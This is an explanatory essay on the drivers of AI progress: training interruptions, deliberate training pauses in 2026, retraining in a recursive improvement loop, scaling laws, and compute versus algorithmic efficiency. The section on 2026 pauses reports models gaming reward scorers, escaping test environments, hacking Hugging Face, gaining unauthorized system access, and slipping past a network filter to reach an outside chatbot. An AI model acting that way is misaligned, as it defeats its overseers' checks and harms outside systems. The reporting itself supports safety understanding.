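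Problems with the GPUs and their memory caused 268 of the unexpected stops. That is 64%, though the paper gives 58.7% because one percentage in its table doesn't match the count beside it. Software bugs caused 54, network switches and cables 35, and unplanned maintenance 32. Individual GPUs were fairly reliable, since at this rate each would cause a stop about once every nine years, but with 16,384 of them, training stopped several times a day.

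One broken GPU can stop all the others, because each does part of the calculation for an update and the next update can't begin until they have combined their results. *MoFa* (2025) describes the usual protection, in which the training program regularly saves a copy of the weights and the other information it needs to continue, called a checkpoint. After a failure, operators replace the faulty equipment and the run resumes from the last checkpoint. The run loses the work done since that checkpoint, plus the time it takes to restart.

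Meta still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. The 466 stops therefore took up less than 130 hours in total, or under 17 minutes each on average. Software handled nearly all of them, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times.

Other runs show a similar pattern. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week on a run with only 480 GPUs. The run's operators kept four spare groups of chips ready. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figures of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3. If failures had risen in proportion to the number of chips, Llama 3's run would have failed every half hour.

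Operators have become much better at recovering from interruptions. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, a 2024 survey, counts more than 40 interruptions in two weeks when Meta trained an earlier model, OPT, on 992 GPUs. It also describes a case in which failures wasted 56% of the total time. By contrast, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, kept 97% of its time productive over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

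How much does this slow AI down? If training compute grows fivefold a year, losing a fraction f of a run's time sets its training compute back by

ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln 5 years.

For a loss of 10%, this is 0.105/1.609, or 0.065 years.

| Share of the run's time lost | Days of growth lost |
|---|---|
| 3% | 7 |
| 10% | 24 |
| 56% | 186 |

A developer that loses 10% of every run stays about 24 days behind where it would otherwise be. The delay doesn't grow, because the loss shrinks each year's run by the same proportion and leaves the growth between them unchanged. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 24 days is worth about 0.9 points, even if we generously assume that all progress comes from training compute. Better recovery could have sped up progress a little while losses were falling from more than half to a few per cent, but further improvements can now add very little.

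### The deliberate stops of 2026

Companies also stopped training on purpose in 2026, several times because of how their models had behaved. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to please its scorers in the wrong way during a reinforcement learning run. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model addressed notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

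In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scorers it trains models on, for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and put them back only after fixing them. Training may well have continued on existing environments, since the freeze applied to changes.

The stops in the summer were larger. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI said it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training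 runs, other research and product work continued while the large run was on hold.

Anthropic had incidents of its own, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. It paused training of unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August, it had resumed most of this training, though some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

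OpenAI stopped training again in September, after an internal model used a gap in a network filter to consult an outside chatbot. It suspended reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most capable models, then resumed both on 1 October. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports an 11-day pause after an incident on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which doesn't fit an 11-day pause. For part of the pause, OpenAI had its agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

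Anthropic's next delay did not follow an incident. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend it if safety work fell short. Smaller-scale research continued, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to slow down enough to keep it safe.

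Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make its successors more capable. The wait doesn't stop training, and work on safety and security is exempt. He wants legislation to require all frontier developers to wait longer, initially 60 to 90 days.

Outsiders can't easily verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that no one outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. But it notes that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, though Anthropic is the only source for its exact length.

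### Whether the pauses slowed progress

The measurements so far show no slowdown. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, within weeks of the August pause, and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed on the existing trend. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) claimed that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, when the first long pauses took place. METR found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, even though Anthropic had frozen or paused parts of its training that year.

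But the measurements could hardly have detected pauses this short. If OpenAI's two pauses had halted all of its progress for 25 days, the company would have lost just under one point on the index, at a rate of 14 points a year. That is less than the two-point gap between Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A six-week halt would lose about 1.6 points. And because the trend follows the best model from any company, a competitor can keep it rising while one developer waits. It is also too early to see the effect of Anthropic's delay, since the affected model won't begin pretraining until January at the earliest.

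The precautions that remain after a pause could delay progress more than the pause itself. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards has caused great cost and delays to frontier research. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors, which is the computation a model does to produce output. If the same overhead applied to all training, a fixed supply of chips would do only 1/1.2, or 83%, of the useful work. By the formula above, that would set progress back 41 days. The real setback is surely smaller, because the monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, not pretraining.

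Reassigning staff may also matter. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders. If progress depends on their ideas and experiments, their absence could slow it for longer than six weeks.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks could decide which company is ahead, but a delay that short at one company has little effect on the pace of the whole field.

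### Retraining and a rapid feedback loop

Pauses may matter more if AI begins to do most AI research and to improve itself recursively. One objection is that developers have to train each new model from scratch, which takes months, so the feedback loop can never run faster than a training run. Tom Davidson examined this objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), which he calls a rough research note.

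Davidson assumes that AI has fully automated AI research and that progress in software would accelerate if retraining took no time. Software has doubled when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. He guesses that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

He then adds retraining as a second step in each cycle. Take a cycle with 12 months of research and 3 months of training. Five doublings of software halve the research to 6 months. Developers can use one more doubling to halve the training to 1.5 months, by training an equally capable model with half the compute. Halving the whole cycle from 15 months to 7.5 therefore takes six doublings instead of five, so acceleration still happens but takes about 20% longer.

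This depends on the starting guess. If one doubling were enough to double the pace without retraining, two would be needed with it, so the slowdown would be much greater. Davidson also assumes that developers can shorten training by dividing it among enough chips. If they can't, retraining could delay the loop much more. But his model also has training start only after research stops. In practice they overlap, which would reduce the delay.

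Davidson's second model gives longer delays. It starts from an AI that took 100 days to train, at a time when software progress is already about ten times faster than in 2025. With retraining, half the computing power goes to research on better algorithms and half to training the AI further. Without retraining, all of it goes to research, and every improvement takes effect at once. Davidson counts the months until capability becomes infinite in the model. In reality, capability would run into some other limit first.

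| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining roughly triples the duration when the first run takes 100 days and roughly doubles it when the run takes 30. The delay is much longer than 20% because this model starts with a long training run and very fast research. If automation arrives gradually, developers will probably have shortened their runs by the time research is that fast, and the first estimate is the better guide. Both models assume the acceleration, so neither is evidence that such a loop will occur. But they are a fairly good answer to the objection, because in both, retraining slows an otherwise accelerating loop without blocking it.

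Unlike retraining, which developers can shorten by making it more efficient, a mandatory 90-day wait would stay at 90 days however good the software became. In a 15-month cycle, it would make little difference, especially since the previous model could go on helping during the wait. If cycles shrank to a month or two, the newest model would always be in its waiting period, and the wait would become one of the main limits on the loop. Anthropic's 14-day period would have the same effect only if cycles were much shorter still.

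### Tireless machines and shared learning

The popular view is right that chips don't need sleep. A training run that is productive 90% of the time does about 7,900 hours of useful work a year, nearly four times a full-time employee's 2,000. Meta did report that Llama 3's training ran 1–2% slower at some times of day, because midday heat affected the chips.

Machines can also learn in parallel and pool the results. During training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different text. The program combines the changes computed from each copy's text and applies the result to every copy. For most of Llama 3's pretraining, each update drew on 16 million tokens, or very roughly 12 million words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need 100 days to finish that much text. People can share what they learn too, but they have to teach it, and each student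 has to practise. Once a model has been trained, a developer can make another thousand with the same abilities by copying a file.

This helps explain why AI can learn so much in a few months, and why self-play and practice on checkable problems are so productive. It doesn't by itself explain why progress is faster now than in 2019, because chips could already run around the clock then and developers could already copy weights. The difference is that developers now use more chips, and each chip can do more.

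## The view that computing power explains the pace

The case for computing power is that models get predictably better when developers train them with more compute, and that developers have raised the training compute of the largest language models about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI, which calls the story of AI progress "dominated by scale", puts the total increase since then at roughly 10,000-fold. On this view, self-training is mainly one use of that compute.

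Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The largest known training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Scaling laws

The evidence that more compute gives better models comes from scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion and measured each one's loss on text not used in its training. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that typically gives the right token a 5% chance has a loss of about 3.

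If a developer divides compute well between a bigger model and more text, they found, the loss L falls smoothly as compute C rises:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05,

where C₀ is a constant. The exponent is small, so improvement is expensive. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, which is a reduction of only 3.4%. Getting from a loss of L₁ to a lower loss of L₂ takes (L₁/L₂)^20 times the compute.

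| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Compute needed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 5.0% | 1 |
| 2.7 | 6.7% | 8 |
| 2.4 | 9.1% | 87 |
| 2.1 | 12.2% | 1,253 |

The loss falls by 0.3 from each row to the next, but the developer has to multiply the compute by 8 for the first step, 10.5 for the second and 14.5 for the last. If compute grows fivefold a year, the first step takes 1.3 years and the last takes 1.7. This is why holders of the view think even steady progress requires exponential growth in compute, and their account fits the roughly straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because other inputs to AI, such as the quality of algorithms, also grew exponentially over the same years.

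Kaplan and colleagues found that making a network much deeper or wider changed its loss by only a few per cent if the number of weights stayed the same.

### The Chinchilla correction

They were less successful in working out how to spend a given amount of compute. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. So

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

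where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. A developer can therefore use the same compute to train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that with ten times the compute, developers should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed roughly this approach for two years. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both learned from about 300 billion tokens.

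Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that these models were too big for the amount of text. They trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since no one can predict text with certainty. The second term is the added loss from having a finite number of weights, and the third is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text. By their estimates, model size and text should grow in about equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times as large and train on about 3.2 times as much text.

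Their main explanation for the earlier error is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. A model ends up with a lower loss if the developer reduces the rate towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and treated the loss partway through a run as the result of a shorter one. That loss was higher than a proper short run would have reached, because the rate had not yet come down. They also used many very small models.

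Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later.

Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often go far beyond that ratio because a small model trained on a great deal of text costs little to run. Chinchilla beat Gopher with no more compute, which counts slightly against the view that computing power explains the pace. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the better allocation of compute between model size and training data cut the compute needed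 by a factor of 1.75 to 4, depending on the size of the model. That saving is useful but smaller than a year's increase in compute at fivefold annual growth.

The newer formula also has diminishing returns. Suppose, for illustration, that both exponents are 0.3. Halving the two penalties takes ten times the weights and ten times the text, and therefore a hundred times the compute. If the penalties add up to 0.8, the first hundredfold increase in compute removes 0.4 and the next removes 0.2, while E stays the same.

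*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that there is no settled explanation for why the loss follows a power law. The pattern has held over a very wide range, but it is an observed regularity, so it could weaken at larger scales without contradicting any known theory.

### Chips, money and time

Training compute can grow because each dollar buys faster chips, because developers spend more on chips, or because they run them for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures are for peak performance, which real training runs don't reach.

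The length of the largest training runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Dividing the fivefold growth by these two factors gives what is left for the amount of hardware, measured by its price:

5 / (1.49 × 1.4) ≈ 2.4.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More performance per dollar | 1.49 | 25% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 21% |
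| More dollars' worth of chips in use at once | 2.4 | 54% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the factors multiply. Longer runs and more hardware both cost money, so the cost of a run should grow by a factor of 5/1.49, or about 3.4, a year. Epoch AI's direct estimate is 3.5. The close match is partly luck, because the chip figure starts in 2023 and the others in 2020. With the chip figure from Epoch AI's work on run lengths, 1.35 times a year, the last row would be 2.6. On either figure, most of the growth in compute comes from spending more money, and only about a quarter comes from Moore's law and its successors.

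Quarterly sales of AI chips in Epoch AI's data add up to about $39 billion in 2023 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of roughly $9.7 billion in total expenses, according to press reports that Epoch AI compiled.

Data centres have grown to match. In September 2024, the largest had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since then. By November 2026, the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. That is over 90 times the number of chips that Meta used for Llama 3. (SpaceXAI is the new name for xAI.) An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40% of that. If a single run could use all of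 Colossus 2, it could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about ten days.

### A study of 809 models

Scaling laws show that compute helps, but not how much of the actual progress it caused. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They recorded the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering.

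They then fitted the regression

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + residual,

where y is the score after correcting for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which avoids the problem that scores flatten out near 100%. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, such as published algorithms. The company effect is the "secret sauce" of the title, meaning whatever lets one company consistently get more from the same compute. The residual is peculiar to each model.

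The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.79, or 2.2. That would raise a score of 50% to 69%. The other effects can be converted into compute too. The effect for the latest period, from mid-2024 to early 2025, is 0.69, so a developer in the earliest period would have needed about 7.5 times the compute, or 10^(0.69/0.79), to get the same score.

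Mertens and colleagues divided the credit using a Shapley decomposition, which averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation in scores, companies alone explain 25%, and the two together explain 50%. Compute adds 40 percentage points if it is added first and 25 if it is added second, so it gets the average, 32.5. Companies add 25 points if they are added first and 10 if they are added second, so they get 17.5.

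Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation, company effects about 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Among the ten major developers, compute explained 45%. In some of the smaller samples, company effects explained up to 34%.

These figures concern differences between models of all sizes. To measure progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in the first period of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B (30.2%), with the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (84.6%). To measure progress below the frontier, they compared the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%, first Google's Flan-UL2 and later Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

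| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the increase in compute was enough to account for the whole gain, and Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance. Below the frontier, other factors mattered more. Minitron 4B did slightly better than Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, and progress shared across developers and company-specific effects contributed about equally to that saving. If the comparison includes smaller developers, the saving is nearly 8,000-fold. However, Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and retraining it, so some of the saving may be compute that was used to train the larger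 model.

Microsoft got about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to show whether they differed from small developers. Even within a single company, some models used compute over 40 times more efficiently than others.

The 80–90% figure probably overstates how much of the industry's progress came from compute. GPT-4 came out during the study's first period and was a much stronger model than Llama 2, so the comparison starts below the frontier. The compute figure at the other end may also be wrong. The study uses a website's estimates to put GPT-4.5's training compute at 10^27.6 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are uncertain, and found that compute remained the main driver when they left them out. But the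 5,000-fold growth in compute from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 depends on both the choice of starting model and the estimate for GPT-4.5.

Starting from GPT-4 greatly reduces compute's share of the credit, to slightly more than half. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, according to tmychow's newsletter post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. With the study's coefficients, a tenfold increase contributes 0.79 to the log-odds, and shared progress contributes 0.69.

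The study's appendix gives another reason for caution. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute added just 0.47 to the log-odds, and shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 50, instead of 7.5. The estimates are rough because the sample is small, but these models are the closest to the frontier. Compute was probably the largest single cause of frontier progress before reasoning models, accounting for between half and four-fifths of it.

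### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have found two new ways to turn compute into capability. One is to do much more reinforcement learning after pretraining. Until then, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). With the new methods for reasoning models, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

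This gave developers a temporary bargain. Suppose a company spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on reinforcement learning, then increases its reinforcement learning spending tenfold every four months, a rate Epoch AI cites as one estimate.

| Months | Reinforcement learning | Total cost of the model | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 million | $202 million | |
| 4 | $20 million | $220 million | 9% |
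| 8 | $200 million | $400 million | 82% |
| 12 | $2 billion | $2.2 billion | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in computing power for reinforcement learning costs little, but the third is extremely expensive. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that the rapid growth could continue for little more than a year. If so, part of the recent speed-up in AI progress was a one-time gain from expanding reinforcement learning while it was still a small part of the budget.

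That year has now passed, and the index for the whole field has not slowed. This suggests that reinforcement learning that used little compute was not the only thing sustaining the trend. It doesn't refute the argument, because companies may have started later or scaled more slowly than the estimate assumes, and total compute kept growing.

The other new use of computing power is to have models reason before they answer. A model does about two operations per weight for each token it writes. A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs about 10¹⁴ operations to write a 500-token answer, and about 10¹⁶ if it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning. A developer can also run the model many times on the same question and take the most common answer, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

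Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns, and the user pays for it with every question, whereas the developer pays for training once. But the supply of this kind of compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the computing capacity behind it grew 2.6 times. The rest of the gain came from running more agent work on each unit of computing power.

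### Better models without bigger training runs

GPT-5 is an obvious counterexample to the compute view. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that continuing the pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining. But GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and it did better on many useful tasks. Some commentators concluded that scaling was dead.

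Defenders of this view have a good reply to the disappointment over GPT-4.5. Tmychow estimated how much pretraining compute alone improves benchmark scores, using Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion weights and came out within eight months of each other. By that estimate, GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected for its compute. It disappointed people because reinforcement learning on a smaller model had become a cheaper way to get the same improvement.

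Supporters of this view can also point out that the final training run uses only part of the compute that goes into a model. Epoch AI finds that final runs use a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest goes to experiments. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run took less.

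This supports treating compute as an important cause, but not the simple version of the theory, in which fivefold growth in training compute produces the progress. The fivefold trend describes the largest models, which have often not been the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. One of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon about ten times GPT-4's. In the Mertens regression, tripling the compute adds only 0.38 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 59%. Most of the gain in time horizon must therefore have come from something other than training compute. Compute for experiments and for longer reasoning could be part of it, as could better algorithms and data.

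### Steady compute and faster progress

Critics can also object that growth in compute did not speed up when progress did. Progress on Epoch AI's index sped up in April 2024, yet training compute has followed roughly the same trend since 2020. According to Epoch AI, growth in the computing power of newly sold chips slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. METR also rules out compute as the cause of the most recent acceleration.

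A defender could answer that developers moved compute to where it did more good. In early 2025, a dollar spent on reinforcement learning bought far more improvement than another dollar spent on pretraining. This is a better answer than saying that the chips companies bought in the 2023 boom took time to install and use. Such a delay could explain some of the timing, but it should also have led to a later jump in training compute, and there is no sign of one.

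This is probably right, but it considerably weakens the case that computing power explains the pace. Developers could have spent the same money on reinforcement learning in 2022, but no one yet knew how to make it work so well on language models. The speed-up therefore needed a discovery about methods, which cheap compute made valuable. Compute explains why progress was fast throughout much better than why it became faster.

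### Limits on further growth

Some sources of growth in training compute have limits that developers may reach soon. Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that the largest runs will reach that length around 2027, or possibly as late as 2029. If run lengths then stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year instead of 5. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, including at several sites.

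The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than the largest training runs. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold, the share that the largest run needs doubles each year. A share of 1% would grow to 64% in six years.

Money may run out sooner. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train in 2025. If that cost grew 3.5-fold each year, a training run in 2030 would cost about $260 billion, more than the world spent on AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. These companies can borrow, but lenders will want to see profits.

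Power is a similar difficulty. The largest sites draw close to a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, and take about two years to build. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks the main trends can continue through 2030. Construction already under way supports this view. Meta's Hyperion site, for example, should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. But the cost makes fivefold growth for four more years hard to believe.

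These limits do not count against compute as an explanation of past progress, but they do make the explanation testable. If growth in training compute slowed from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, its yearly contribution would fall by about 43%, since ln 2.5 / ln 5 is 0.57. If the index kept rising at the same rate, compute would have mattered less than its advocates think, unless experiments or longer reasoning had made up the difference.

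## The view that better algorithms and data explain the pace

People who credit better algorithms and data can point to the models that far surpassed GPT-4 with little more training compute. They think developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computation, so models can improve even when compute doesn't increase. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better algorithms, data and training techniques among the ways to raise this compute efficiency.

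### How researchers measure compute efficiency

Suppose that reaching a certain score took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 and 3 × 10²⁴ a year later, so compute efficiency tripled. A developer who now uses the original 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP gets a model that would have needed about 27 × 10²⁴ with the old methods. This larger number is the model's effective compute.

The simplest way to estimate the trend is to pick a narrow band of capability, plot the training compute of every model in the band against its release date, and measure how steeply the compute falls. The alternative is to fit one equation relating compute, time and capability to many models at once. This uses more of the data, but the estimate depends on whether the equation has the right form.

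Epoch AI's review, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives an example that uses only a few models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions. Other GPT models show how MMLU scores rise with pretraining compute, so one can estimate how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score. By this estimate, compute efficiency improved by a factor of two to five each year.

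Comparing only two models can give a badly wrong estimate of how fast efficiency improves. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

### Estimates from 3 to 20 times a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is the usual starting point. It used data on hundreds of models and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year (2^(12/8)). The total gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 22,000 times.

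Ho and colleagues estimated the rate again in December 2025, using the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of a single measure of performance. Their three methods gave 6, 10 and 20 times a year. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, got a median of 16, and his overall guess was 20. His figure is for catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing capability falls.

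| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct observation | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Ho and colleagues, simple regression | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, overall guess (2025) | 20 | 2 to 200 |

The figures come from Epoch AI's review. Scher's range is an 80% interval, the direct-observation range is the spread of individual estimates, and the others are 95% intervals.

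These ranges are very wide. Few models are usable for the estimates, because developers often don't disclose training compute and benchmarks saturate too quickly to follow for long. The statistical methods also rely on assumptions that are plainly false. The 2024 paper assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given time, but Mertens and colleagues found 40-fold differences in efficiency even within one company. If developers with better methods also tend to train bigger models, the equation can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the methods. Parker Whitfill showed that correcting for this could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower, which Ho, reviewing his own paper, calls potentially devastating.

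Catch-up progress is probably faster than progress at the frontier, because a developer trying to match an old model can train on the outputs of a better one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Together, the two models took 103% of the original compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but it doesn't give a developer at the frontier a way to get past its best model.

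Most of the estimates also miss much of the improvement in post-training, the reinforcement learning and other training that follows pretraining, because developers publish little about what it costs. The first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold saving, which is a factor of about 3.2 a year when spread over two years. Including it would raise an underlying rate of threefold a year to nearly tenfold.

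Ho's own best guess, with post-training included, is a gain of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He admits that this guess could easily change. Tuning models to benchmarks probably inflates the measured gains somewhat, so 10 may be a little high. It's hard to be much more precise than "several times a year".

### Dividing the credit

If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. The two factors multiply, so logarithms are the natural way to divide the credit:

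compute's share = ln 5 / ln 15 = 1.609 / 2.708 ≈ 59%.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Compute's share | Efficiency's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 15 | 59% | 41% |
| 6 | 30 | 47% | 53% |
| 10 | 50 | 41% | 59% |
| 20 | 100 | 35% | 65% |
| 50 | 250 | 29% | 71% |

If the Epoch Capabilities Index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, compute accounts for 8.3 points of the index's 14-point annual gain when efficiency triples each year, and 5.8 points when efficiency grows tenfold. Either compute or efficiency could therefore be the larger contributor within Ho's interval.

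The shares also depend on which models are compared. In a line of leading models whose training compute tripled in two and a half years, compute grew only 1.55 times a year. Its share then falls to 29% if efficiency tripled each year and to 16% if efficiency grew tenfold each year. These figures understate compute's total contribution because they leave out experiments and longer reasoning, but they show why people looking at different models can disagree so much about the cause of progress.

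All of these calculations also treat efficiency as the progress that compute doesn't explain. To learn what efficiency consists of, researchers have to remove the improvements and measure the effect.

### Removing innovations one at a time

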